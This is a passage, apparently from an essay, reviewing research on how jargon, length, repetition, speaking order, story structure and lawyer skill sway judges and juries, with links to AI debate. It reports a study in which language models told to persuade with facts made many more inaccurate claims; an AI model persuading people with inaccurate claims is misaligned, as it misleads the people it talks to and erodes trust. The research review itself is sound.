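Cruz and Lombrozo found that participants were more satisfied with explanations that contained jargon, even though they understood them less well. The effect appeared even when the jargon consisted of invented words. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that laypeople notice gaps in a poor explanation but assume that the technical term fills them. That assumption is reasonable when the speaker is a scientist, who usually knows what the term stands for, but not when the speaker is an advocate with no explanation to give. Jargon inflated the ratings of poor explanations less when participants first tried to write explanations of their own.

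A judge who fills the gap in this way relies on the speaker's knowledge, so the effect of jargon should depend on who uses it. In the mock-jury film by Cooper and colleagues, technical language seemed to help the eminent expert and hurt the less eminent one. Averaged over the two, it made almost no difference. The groups were small, but two other experiments also suggest that the effect depends on the speaker.

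*The Power of Language* describes an ambulance attendant with little medical training who turned "three days" into "seventy-two hours" and said he was "not cognizant" of things he had forgotten. For the study, an actor recorded similar testimony in this stilted style and in ordinary formal English. Listeners rated the witness less convincing in the stilted version (2.05, against 3.19 in formal English) and less competent (slightly below zero, against 2.19). *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication* reports that jargon made a science talk harder for Americans to follow whether the speaker had a standard American or a Hispanic accent, but reduced the speaker's credibility only when the accent was Hispanic. Listeners seem to hold difficult language against speakers unless they already take them to be experts.

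Jargon can also affect a party who never uses it. Temple Law's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?*, an article by a former prosecutor, describes a 2026 experiment by Olivia Bullock in which more than 1,000 mock jurors read expert testimony in a financial fraud case. One version used terms such as "embezzlement" and "insolvency litigation", and the other used everyday words such as "theft" and "bankruptcy trials". Jurors found the jargon harder to process, and those who found the testimony harder were more likely to vote guilty, although they were less confident in their verdicts. Bullock suggests that jurors may blame the defendant for their discomfort when they cannot follow a witness.

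A simpler explanation is that the technical wording itself may have suggested guilt. One pair of terms was "fraudulent conveyances" and "debt transfers". Only the technical version contains an accusation of fraud, which a juror in a fraud trial has good reason to notice. The link between difficulty and guilty votes is also only a correlation between two of the jurors' responses. Even if the misplaced blame is real, the experiment included no defence expert, whose own jargon might have made jurors suspicious of the prosecution or simply confused them further.

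Plain language also has drawbacks. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) reviews evidence that readers of simple texts can overestimate how well they understand the subject, and may think the author less of an expert. A juror who overestimates her understanding of toxicology may then see less reason to wait for the other side's expert.

### Long answers and many claims

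Powerless speech makes testimony longer without making it more persuasive. In the ambulance case, the powerless tapes lasted about nine and a half minutes or more and the powerful ones less than eight, though the facts were the same. Extra length helps an advocate more when it looks like extra reasoning. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely an AI model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

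An advocate can also fill the available time with more factual claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this. It covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 707 political issues and 19 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The study measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

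The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. One was to be as persuasive as possible, and the others named a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or concentrating on facts and evidence. The facts and evidence instruction worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

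Accuracy fell at the same time. A model with web access checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5, a larger model, showed a similar drop in two experiments.

These percentages alone do not show that people fell for falsehoods. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims with the instruction, compared with at most 8 accurate and about 2 inaccurate without it. Listeners therefore heard several times as many false claims with the instruction, but also about twice as many true ones, which are a good reason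 to be more persuaded.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the false claims helped persuade people by telling one model, Llama3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to reveal much. In a more informative analysis of all conditions, they accounted for the total number of claims and found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason those claims persuade. The researchers also varied the number of claims only indirectly, through the instructions, which may have changed the conversations in other ways.

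The models had no opponent, and an opponent could change the result in either direction. Suppose an advocate makes 25 claims, 10 of them false, and the other side has time to answer five. Even if all five answers rebut false claims, the other five false claims go unchallenged, and a judge who treats silence as agreement will accept them. Gentzkow and Kamenica's argument for competition doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that nobody can drown out anyone else's information. But a judge who sees five errors exposed may stop believing the remaining claims, much as readers lost faith in confident witnesses after one mistake. The political experiment does not show which response is more common, and most of its questions had no correct answer to compare with the participants' opinions. Researchers have also examined long-winded and jargon-filled arguments in debates between AI systems,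 where an opponent is present.

### Repeating the same claim

An advocate with only one good claim can repeat it, and trial lawyers have many chances to do so in opening statements, questions to witnesses and closing arguments. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is processing fluency, meaning that a statement is easier to process the second time and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

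In the standard experiment, people read a list of trivia statements, some true and some false, and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes repeated statements with new ones. In *The Truth About the Truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies and found that repeated statements scored about half a standard deviation higher than new ones. Where researchers compared ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounters, ratings rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a difference of half a standard deviation means that a randomly chosen repeated statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 64% of the time.

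Repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who know the answer. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. People who could correctly name the kilt on a later test still rated such statements as truer if they had read them before, so they did not always use what they knew. A higher rating is not the same as belief, because a statement can move from "definitely false" to "probably false", but a shift that small may be enough to help an advocate win a close case.

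Trivia studies also differ from trials in that participants have no reason to suspect deception and hear nobody argue the opposite. In a trial, both lawyers repeat their main claims, so repetition should do the most harm when one side has more time, more witnesses or more money to spend on publicity.

### One voice or several

Several independent witnesses who agree provide more evidence than one witness who repeats himself. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) found that people do not distinguish these cases well. Participants read opinions from members of a group and estimated how common an opinion was in the whole group. They thought it was more common when three members expressed it than when only one did, but also when one member expressed it three times instead of once, even though the repetition gave them no information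 about other members' opinions. The participants were judging popularity. For the effect to change an unsophisticated judge's view of what is true, the judge would also have to take popularity as a sign of truth.

Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Repetition, Not Number of Sources*, studied repetition in a setting closer to a courtroom. People watched a video of a crime and then read three eyewitness reports that contained misleading details. A detail appeared in one report or in all three, and the reports came from either one eyewitness or three. Repeated details misled people more often, and the number of eyewitnesses made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, people who had not seen the video were more confident in repeated claims, again regardless of how many witnesses made them.

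This pattern could mean that people give a single witness too much credit for repeating himself and three separate witnesses too little credit for agreeing. Both errors would hurt an advocate with a true case and real corroboration, because her opponent could match her three witnesses with one who repeats himself.

The log-odds sum shows how large the first error can be. In the earlier example, one animal study for the plaintiff and one survey for the company left a 67% probability that PCBs had caused the cancer. If the plaintiff calls three experts who all rely on that animal study, a juror who counts it three times adds 4.16 instead of 1.39 and reaches a probability of 97%. Counting the study three times is a mistake even if the experts are all honest and the study is sound.

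Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for this kind of double-counting with numbers. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from the signals of four equally reliable computers. One group saw all four signals. Another group saw the first signal and three reports, each of which averaged the first signal with one of the others. If the first signal was 200 and the others were 100, the second group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150. The right estimate is the average of the original signals, 125, and participants could work it out from what they saw. Someone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 162.5, because the first signal is included in all of them.

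Many participants made a similar mistake, even though the researchers had told them how the reports were produced. Others largely avoided it. Most of those who made it could do the necessary arithmetic but did not see that the problem required it. Their estimates improved a great deal when the researchers directed their attention to the original signals.

Opposing advocates could provide that direction. The company's lawyer has an incentive to ask each of the plaintiff's experts which studies they relied on, and to tell the jury that all three named the same one. A juror can follow this point more easily than a criticism of the study itself, since she doesn't need to know any toxicology to see that the experts share a single source. However, Enke and Zimmermann's participants got their help from neutral experimenters, and nobody tried to persuade them that the three reports were independent.

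### Rebuttals that restate the claim

An advocate usually has to repeat a claim to deny it. If repetition makes a claim seem truer, a rebuttal might help the opponent, especially once the judge has forgotten the details and remembers only that she has heard the claim before.

In *How Warnings About False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) told older adults either once or several times that certain consumer claims were false. The repeated warnings helped at first, but three days later, people warned several times were more likely than people warned once to remember the false claims as true.

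Later experiments have mostly found the opposite. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017), in *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation*, gave people fictional news reports and then retracted a piece of information in them. Retractions that restated the false information reduced its influence more than retractions that did not mention it. Restating the claim may help because readers see it alongside the reason for doubting it, and so can tell which belief to change.

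Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?*, tested the case in which restating a false claim seems most dangerous, when the audience has never heard it. They ran three experiments with 1,718 participants and measured beliefs after a week. Results varied between experiments, but overall, people who had seen a false claim only in a correction believed it no more than people who had never seen it. An advocate therefore has little reason to avoid restating the claim she is answering, and a vague denial may leave the judge unsure what she is denying.

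In these experiments, no rival defended the original claim after it was corrected. A juror hears one interested party make a claim and another deny it, and nobody tells her which statement is the correction. If she cannot follow the reasons for the denial, she may know only that she has heard the claim twice and that the lawyers disagree about it. This situation is common in trials, but the research on corrections has not reproduced it.

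## Who speaks first, who speaks last and who tells a story

Legal systems differ on which order of speaking is fair when two advocates contradict each other. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, compare two of these systems. In US federal criminal trials, the prosecution gives its closing argument, the defence answers, and the prosecution then replies. German law gives the defendant the last word. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when what comes first has more influence, and a recency effect when what comes last does. A judge who followed the log-odds rule would show neither effect, because the order in which terms are added does not change their sum.

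### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn published a widely used account of order effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a judge starts with some belief and moves it up or down each time she hears a new piece of evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the model in this notation:

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(eₖ) − R]

Cₖ is the judge's belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, after she has heard the k-th piece of evidence, eₖ. Cₖ₋₁ is her belief just before that. The strength of the evidence, judged on its own, is s(eₖ), and R is the reference point with which she compares it. The adjustment weight wₖ sets how far she moves. For a question such as guilt, Hogarth and Einhorn set R at 0 and let strength run from −1 (entirely against the claim) to +1 (entirely for it). The weight then depends on her current belief:

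- for unfavourable evidence, wₖ = α × Cₖ₋₁
- for favourable evidence, wₖ = β × (1 − Cₖ₋₁)

Here α and β are the judge's sensitivities to unfavourable and favourable evidence. Unfavourable evidence lowers a belief more when the belief starts high, because it has further to fall, and favourable evidence raises it more when it starts low.

Suppose both sensitivities are 1, the judge starts with a belief of 0.5, and she hears one item of strength +0.4 and one of strength −0.4. If the favourable item comes first, her belief rises by 0.5 × 0.4 to 0.7, then falls by 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.42. If the favourable item comes last, her belief falls by 0.5 × 0.4 to 0.3, then rises by 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.58. She should end at 0.5 in both cases, because the two items cancel on the log-odds scale, but in the model whoever speaks last gains eight percentage points.

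Algebra shows that, with both sensitivities at 1, the gap between the two orders is the product of the two items' strengths, ignoring their signs, whatever the starting belief. Here the gap is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Order should therefore matter most when both sides have strong evidence. Two opposing items of strength 0.8 would leave the judge's belief at 0.18 or 0.82, depending on which came last. Lower sensitivities shrink the gap.

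*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, a 1993 test of the model, supported this prediction. Participants gave more weight to later items when the items conflicted, and this recency effect was larger when the items differed more in strength. Training meant to help participants understand the task did not remove the effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains that the model predicts no order effect when every item points the same way. When an advocate speaks should therefore matter only if someone is arguing the opposite.

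The formula can also produce primacy if the judge's attention fades. Suppose her sensitivity drops from 1 to 0.5 between the two items in the first example. She ends at 0.56 if the favourable item came first and at 0.44 if it came last. With items of these strengths, the first speaker has the advantage when the judge's sensitivity to the second item is below about 0.71.

Hogarth and Einhorn also predicted that order effects depend on the task, as Qiao and Lagnado summarise in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*. When the task is short and simple, people who give a single judgment at the end should show primacy, and people who give a new judgment after each item should show recency. In a complex task, such as deciding a legal case, both groups should show recency, because it is hard to hold all the evidence in mind until the end. People would instead update their judgment as they go and give more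 weight to what they heard most recently.

*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant by McKenzie and colleagues in which people compare evidence with a minimum acceptable strength, R, instead of with zero. Favourable evidence that falls short of R can then count against the side that presented it. Suppose R is 0.3 and a juror puts the probability that the defendant is innocent at 0.5. A defence witness of strength 0.1 would lower that probability to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3) = 0.4, so the defence would do better not to call the witness.

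Recency can also arise more simply, if people give too little weight to what they already believe. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants watched beads come out of one of two hidden boxes and, after each draw, estimated which box it was. Their final estimates were higher when the more informative beads came late than when the same beads came early, and the researchers attributed this to underweighting of prior beliefs. In the PCB example, adding the log-odds from the animal study and the survey gives a probability of 67% in either order. A juror who shrinks her running total by a fifth before adding each new item reaches about 60% if the company speaks last and 70% if the plaintiff does.

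### Mock trials that disagree

In a 1972 experiment, Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli varied whether mock jurors heard the prosecution's or the defence's evidence first, and whether each side's evidence ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak. Engel and his co-authors report that there was a significant recency effect in three of the four conditions. In Costabile and Klein (2005), jurors convicted more often when they heard a crucial piece of incriminating evidence from the last witness rather than the first.

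Donald Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, tested Thibaut and Walker's claim that recency is pervasive in criminal trials. He argued that earlier experiments had not imitated courtroom procedure well enough, so he kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. He found primacy instead, with simulated jurors convicting most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses, and the most damaging parts of their testimony, came first.

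Some of these findings may not really conflict, because the experiments changed the order of different things. Walker and his colleagues swapped the two sides, while Pennington rearranged witnesses and testimony within an ordinary trial. The side that speaks last might have an advantage even if a prosecutor does better by opening his case with his best witness. That would reconcile Pennington's results with Walker's, but not with those of Costabile and Klein, who found that incriminating evidence did more damage when it came at the end.

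Memory may account for part of the remaining conflict. *Ordering Proof* (Spottswood, 2015) notes that mock jurors' memory of the evidence partly explained Costabile and Klein's result. Spottswood expects recency when the evidence is plentiful and difficult and the decision follows at once. In a real trial, lawyers work to make their evidence memorable, and jurors decide only after a pause for the judge's instructions or other business. He therefore thinks American courts subtly favour the side that speaks first. If he is right, an experiment that collects verdicts as soon as the evidence ends may find recency that a slower trial would not produce. He admits it is uncertain whether laboratory findings apply to courtrooms, and he proposes testing different orders in a few federal districts.

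Recency, the tendency to give later evidence more weight, also depends on when people are asked for their judgment. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) asked some participants for the probability of guilt after every piece of evidence, and these participants always showed recency. Those who answered only at the end showed it only if they had received background information on the case.

Qiao and Lagnado examined the same issue in 2025 with a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. Their 159 online participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Half judged the defendant after every piece, and the others only after each side's complete set. In the piece-by-piece group, participants' final estimates of the probability of guilt averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did,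 and guilty verdicts were also more common when the prosecution came last. In the group that judged complete sets, order had no significant effect on either measure. That contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction that in complex cases people will give more weight to later evidence however they respond, although Qiao and Lagnado acknowledge that eight pieces of evidence may not have made the case complex enough.

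They also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. From those answers and each participant's previous estimate, they calculated what the new estimate should be under probability theory. The piece-by-piece group stayed close to these figures at every stage, yet the order of the evidence still changed their final estimates. Either the same evidence looked stronger to people who read it later, or many errors, each too small to detect, added up. The belief-adjustment model doesn't allow for the first possibility, because it treats the strength of each item as fixed. The other group did worse when the defence came last. Their estimates of guilt then averaged 50%, although their own answers implied 63%.

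In a second experiment with 93 participants, people judged the opening side's evidence piece by piece and the closing side's evidence all at once. Guilt ratings averaged 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that was not statistically significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that speaking last helps when the judge assesses the last speaker's evidence one piece at a time. But each group had fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Qiao and Lagnado also did not test the reverse arrangement, in which people judge only the closing side's evidence piece by piece, which would test their conclusion most directly.

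An older experiment does not fit this pattern. Stone (1969) had mock jurors mark a tentative verdict after reading each side's case, which should have encouraged recency, but he found clear primacy. Jurors may find it harder to abandon a verdict than a probability estimate, which is what Kerstholt and Jackson asked for. However, Engel and his colleagues also asked for a provisional verdict and found recency.

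Ordinary jurors don't state a probability after every witness, so in this respect they resemble the participants who judged complete cases. Some of the recency effects that researchers have found may come from questioning participants partway through a case. Asking a judge for her view after every speech could create the order effect that the procedure was designed to measure.

### Evidence arranged as a story

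The belief-adjustment model treats a juror as someone who keeps a running score. In the 1980s Nancy Pennington, a different researcher from the Pennington who found primacy, and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors work more like historians. Trial evidence arrives in fragments, out of sequence and with gaps, and the meaning of one witness's statement often depends on what another said days earlier. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, describe three stages by which jurors turn such material into a verdict:

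1. The juror builds a story that explains the evidence, with causes, goals, actions and consequences. She fills gaps from her knowledge of similar events and of what a complete story contains.
2. She learns what each possible verdict requires, mostly from the judge's instructions at the end of the trial.
3. She looks for the verdict that best fits her story. In a self-defence case, for example, she may have to decide whether a man "pinned against a wall" counts as "unable to escape".

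Jurors accept a story if it accounts for the evidence and is complete, consistent and plausible. They are more confident if no rival story seems equally good. They base their verdict on the story they have built and no longer go back to the separate items of evidence.

Pennington and Hastie tested the model in 1988 with material from a real trial in which a man named Johnson had killed a man named Caldwell. The prosecution called it murder and the defence called it self-defence. In one of the two experiments, as described by OnFiction, a blog on the psychology of fiction, participants read 119 statements of evidence, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more statements from the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember things that no witness had said but that the prosecution's story implied. Those who had acquitted showed the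 same pattern for the defence's story. The test cannot show whether people remembered best the evidence that had led them to their verdict or whether the verdict shaped what they remembered.

The other experiment varied the order of the statements and so provides better evidence of cause. According to the student website Get Revising, 130 students took part and heard the trial on tape. Each side's evidence followed either the sequence of events in that side's story or the sequence in which witnesses had testified. The guilty verdicts in the four groups were:

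| | Defence evidence in story order | Defence evidence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution evidence in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution evidence in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Of the students, 78% convicted when only the prosecution's evidence came in story order, and 31% did when only the defence's did. Conviction rates were similar in the two groups where both sides used the same arrangement (59% and 63%), so a side benefited from being the only one with a well-ordered story. Half the distance between 78% and 31% on the log-odds scale is about 1.0, twice the hypothetical cue in the earlier example. The groups had only about 32 students each, so the true figure could be much larger or smaller, but a gap of 47 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

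Story order adds no evidence, so it is a presentation cue. Unlike a confident tone, it helps the juror understand what she has heard, which should improve her judgment. But she may end up understanding one side better than the other. A prosecutor who calls his witnesses in the order of events gains an advantage over a defence lawyer who has to fit her witnesses around their working hours, and that advantage has nothing to do with what Johnson did.

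Hastie and Pennington warn that a story's consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of its sources and the strength of the inferences that hold it together. Jurors also judge plausibility by comparison with events they already know. Many think of a stolen child and a ransom note when they hear "kidnapping", and jurors convict less often when a kidnapping looks different, even if it meets the legal definition. An advocate whose true account is unusual is therefore at a disadvantage against an opponent with a false but familiar one.

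Hastie and Pennington based the model mainly on criminal cases. They had not studied trials that arouse strong prejudice or emotion, and a few of their mock jurors did not go through all the stages. The model may fit a dispute such as the PCB case less well, because both experts agree about the man's life and disagree about what PCBs do to human cells. The researchers also observed four trial judges working through two of the cases. The judges built stories too, but spent much more time on the credibility of witnesses and on the inferences from evidence to conclusion. They often reached a verdict by comparing the story with earlier cases they remembered.

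### When an early leaning changes later evidence

A juror who is building a story may start to interpret new evidence to fit it. According to Dan Simon and other psychologists who study this process, the evidence pushes the juror towards a conclusion, and the emerging conclusion changes how strong each piece of evidence looks to her. They call this change a coherence shift. In the PCB case, a juror who began to favour the plaintiff might come to think that rats resemble people rather closely and that the company's survey was careless. In terms of log-odds, she would be counting her conclusion as evidence for itself.

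One would expect coherence shifts to help whoever speaks first, because the opening advocate gives the juror a leaning that affects how she interprets the reply. Engel and his colleagues saw that the theory could also favor the last speaker, since the latest evidence might be the most active in a juror's mind when her interpretation settles. They tested both possibilities in experiments with 221 and then 332 participants. Their 2020 article, *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments*, addresses the same question.

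Participants acted as jurors in the case of Hans, an employee accused of stealing money from his company's safe. Only a few people knew the code to the safe, and an eyewitness said he had seen Hans at the scene. Another witness had seen Hans shortly afterwards in a place he could hardly have reached in time. Participants saw each piece of evidence once on a screen and could not go back. The incriminating evidence came first, came last or alternated with the exculpating evidence, though the first experiment left out the version in which it came last. Halfway through, the researchers asked about half the participants which verdict they were leaning towards.

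To measure coherence shifts, the researchers had participants rate similar evidence before the case and after the verdict. The first ratings were about harmless situations, such as how strongly an eyewitness's confident identification suggested that a certain person had brought flowers for a colleague. The second were about the corresponding evidence against Hans. Ratings moved towards the chosen verdict by 0.42 points on the 11-point scale in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. These shifts are real but small, at 4% to 5% of the scale. Because the second rating came after the verdict, some of the movement may be participants justifying a decision they had already made.

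In the second experiment, participants were most likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came last and least likely when it came first (p = .0002 for the difference), so the shifts did not produce primacy. In the first experiment, which pointed the same way, order clearly affected estimates of guilt, but its direct effect on verdicts was not significant. The next table gives the values from the researchers' statistical model for participants in the second experiment who had to state a leaning.

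| Order of the evidence | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Alternating | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exculpating first | 12% | 64% | 58% |

People who had seen only the incriminating half were the most inclined to convict at that point, but the least inclined by the end. Participants who had to state an early leaning gave much the same final verdicts as those who did not, whatever the order. After adjusting for order, those who leaned towards guilt gave final estimates about 24 percentage points higher than those who leaned the other way. But participants formed these leanings themselves. Someone who finds eyewitnesses convincing will lean towards guilt early and still think Hans guilty at the end, even if the leaning itself has no effect.

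Engel and his colleagues think participants corrected for having heard a one-sided first half. If so, some of them corrected too far. The researchers had chosen a version of the case in which the calculated probability of Hans's guilt is above 99.9%. If that figure is roughly right, which depends on the assumptions behind it, hearing the defence last took these jurors further from the truth. Putting the defence last fits the researchers' main concern, preventing false convictions, but it leads to more false acquittals. The experiment also had no lawyers. An advocate who opens with a persuasive account of what the evidence will mean might create a firmer leaning than a list of facts on a screen. In 1985 Wells, Wrightsman and Miene found that the defence won more acquittals when it made its opening statement early in the trial.

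### Naming a number first

Advocates sometimes argue over an amount, such as the length of a prison sentence or a sum in damages. When people see or hear a number before making an estimate, their estimate tends to move towards it, even when the number gives them little information. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, and the side that speaks first can set one.

In *The Last Word in Court*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) studied sentencing recommendations, which the prosecution makes before the defence. They argued that having the last word, which is supposed to protect the defendant, hides a disadvantage, because the prosecutor's number influences the defence lawyer as well as the judge. A defence lawyer who has just heard a demand for a long sentence asks for a longer one than she otherwise would, so the prosecutor influences both numbers the judge hears. According to Spottswood,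 Englich and her colleagues suggest that the defendant should have the first word in such cases.

Suppose the prosecutor asks for 36 months, the defence lawyer had planned to ask for 12, and the judge tends to settle halfway between the two requests. The sentence would be 24 months. If the prosecutor's demand leads the defence lawyer to ask for 18 instead, the sentence becomes 27 months, even though the judge treats both sides alike. A defence lawyer can guard against this by deciding on her number before she hears the prosecutor's, although the prosecutor's number may still influence the judge directly.

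This finding does not contradict the recency effect that Engel and his colleagues found. Their jurors weighed fixed evidence about whether Hans stole the money, and nobody could weaken the defence's case after hearing the prosecution. A judge may also be right to give the prosecutor's number some weight, since prosecutors know what sentences similar offenders have received. But a prosecutor who expects this has a reason to ask for more than he thinks fair.

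### Answering the other side's case

An advocate who speaks second can also hear the opposing case before deciding what to say, which is an advantage even if the judge is unbiased. Most mock trials exclude this advantage and measure only how order affects the judge, because the experimenters fix the evidence in advance and change only its order.

D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021), in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, analyse the opposite case, in which the judge reasons perfectly. Both advocates know which witnesses are available and can call any of them. Witnesses cannot lie, but an advocate may choose not to call them. If the available witnesses could always prove guilt or innocence, order would make no difference, for the same reason that the seller in the food-label example ends up revealing the fat content. When the witnesses can prove only part of what happened, they show that an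 advocate can do better by speaking second than by speaking first, and never does worse.

Their main example is easier to follow with invented names and numbers. A neighbour and a barman can each give testimony that rules out one innocent explanation of the facts but leaves guilt open. A recording, if there is one, proves guilt. Four situations are possible:

| True situation | How likely it is | Available evidence |
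|---|---|---|
| Innocent, version A | 5% | Neighbour |
| Innocent, version B | 35% | Neighbour and barman |
| Innocent, version C | 35% | Barman |
| Guilty | 25% | Neighbour, barman and recording |

The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is more than 80% likely. Suppose the defence speaks first and the defendant is guilty. If the defence calls both the neighbour and the barman, the prosecution plays the recording and wins. If the defence calls only the neighbour, the prosecution can safely withhold the recording. The judge then hears only the neighbour, as in version A. Since guilt is five times as likely as version A, she puts it at 83% and convicts. The prosecution would have won this case anyway. It gains in version A, where the neighbour is the only witness and the judge convicts an innocent man because she can't tell his case from a guilty man's.

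When the prosecution speaks first and the defence second, the prosecution has to play the recording if the defendant is guilty. If it showed only the neighbour, the defence would call the barman. The judge would then see both witnesses, as she would in version B, and guilt would no longer be likely enough for her to convict. A judge who sees no recording can therefore conclude that there is none, so she acquits the innocent man in version A and makes no mistakes.

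In this example, the order that helps the defendant also helps the judge. D'Agostino and Seidmann prove that whenever the judge prefers one order, each advocate would rather speak second. In other cases, letting the prosecution speak second may prevent errors, so the judge should not automatically give the defendant that place. They also find that a defendant who chooses the order after seeing which witnesses are available does no better than one who always speaks second. These results depend on both sides having access to the same witnesses. Otherwise, an advocate may prefer to speak first.

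An unsophisticated judge might never ask why the prosecution played no recording, but she can still benefit when a second speaker responds directly to what she has just heard. Insko's mock jurors in 1962 read one statement from each side, and some statements discussed the opposing evidence while others ignored it. When only one of the two statements dealt with both sides' evidence, that statement had the advantage, whether it came first or second. Speaking second makes it easier to address the other side's evidence, because the advocate knows what he has to answer.

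The second speaker, whether a lawyer or an AI debater, may win more often because judges remember the last speech better or because speaking second allows a better reply. Researchers can separate these explanations by recording both speeches and playing them to new judges in the opposite order. The advantage comes from the judges' memory if it moves to the speech now played last, and from what the original second speaker was able to say in reply if he keeps it.

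## How much the advocate's skill changes the outcome

Experiments on speaking order fix each side's material in advance, so the advocates' skill can't affect the result. In a real dispute, advocates have to find the evidence, choose and present the arguments, and answer the other side. Clients pay heavily for lawyers who are supposed to do this well, but a lawyer's record is poor evidence of skill. Abrams and Yoon (2007) point out in *The Luck of the Draw* that clients look for the best lawyer they can afford, while lawyers look for the clients with the strongest cases. A lawyer who often wins may simply choose strong cases, while a brilliant defender who attracts clients with weak cases will have a worse record than she deserves. Researchers can adjust for the charge and the defendant's criminal record, but lawyers may also choose cases based on details that databases don't record.

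Random assignment solves this problem by giving each lawyer about the same mix of strong and weak cases, but it does not show why one lawyer does better than another. A lawyer might find an alibi witness whom a less diligent lawyer would have missed, in which case the jury hears better evidence and is right to acquit more readily. She might also just charm the jury without changing the evidence. In the log-odds sum, skill can add to the evidence term or the presentation term, and we can infer only the total from verdicts.

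### Lawyers assigned at random

Since April 1993, every fifth murder defendant in Philadelphia who cannot afford a lawyer has been assigned to the Defender Association, a non-profit organisation of salaried public defenders. Judges appoint private lawyers for the other four. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) used this rule to compare the two kinds of lawyer in cases from 1994 to 2005. Some defendants do not keep the kind of lawyer the rule gives them, for instance when the public defenders have a conflict of interest, so Anderson and Heaton used a method called instrumental variables. In its simplest form, this method compares everyone the rule assigned to a public defender with everyone else, then scales up the difference to allow for those who ended up with a different kind of lawyer.

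Compared with appointed lawyers, the public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their expected time in prison by 24%, and their chance of a life sentence by 62%. These reductions are proportional, so a 50% conviction rate would fall to about 40%. The number of charges on which defendants were found guilty did not differ, which suggests that many clients who escaped a murder conviction were still convicted of something else. When Anderson and Heaton applied the methods of older studies, which had no random assignment, they found far smaller effects.

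The Philadelphia study compares two ways of organising a defence, which differ in more than courtroom persuasion. The public defenders work in pairs, with investigators and with specialists who gather evidence about the defendant's life for the sentencing stage. They have a budget for some expert witnesses, while an appointed lawyer has to ask a judge for the money. Judges and lawyers told Anderson and Heaton that the system made appointed lawyers less likely to prepare as well as the public defenders. Much of the effect may therefore come from better evidence. The lower conviction rate also doesn't show that verdicts became more accurate, since nobody knows which defendants were guilty.

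Abrams and Yoon compared lawyers within one office, the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, so differences between organisations cannot explain their results. The office assigns felony cases to its lawyers at random. The study covered 76 defenders and 11,866 cases begun between 2003 and 2005. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than clients of one at the 10th percentile, and their expected sentences were 1.2 months shorter. Clients of a lawyer with ten years in the office spent 17% less time behind bars, on average, than clients of one in her first year. The rank of a lawyer's law school made no significant difference.

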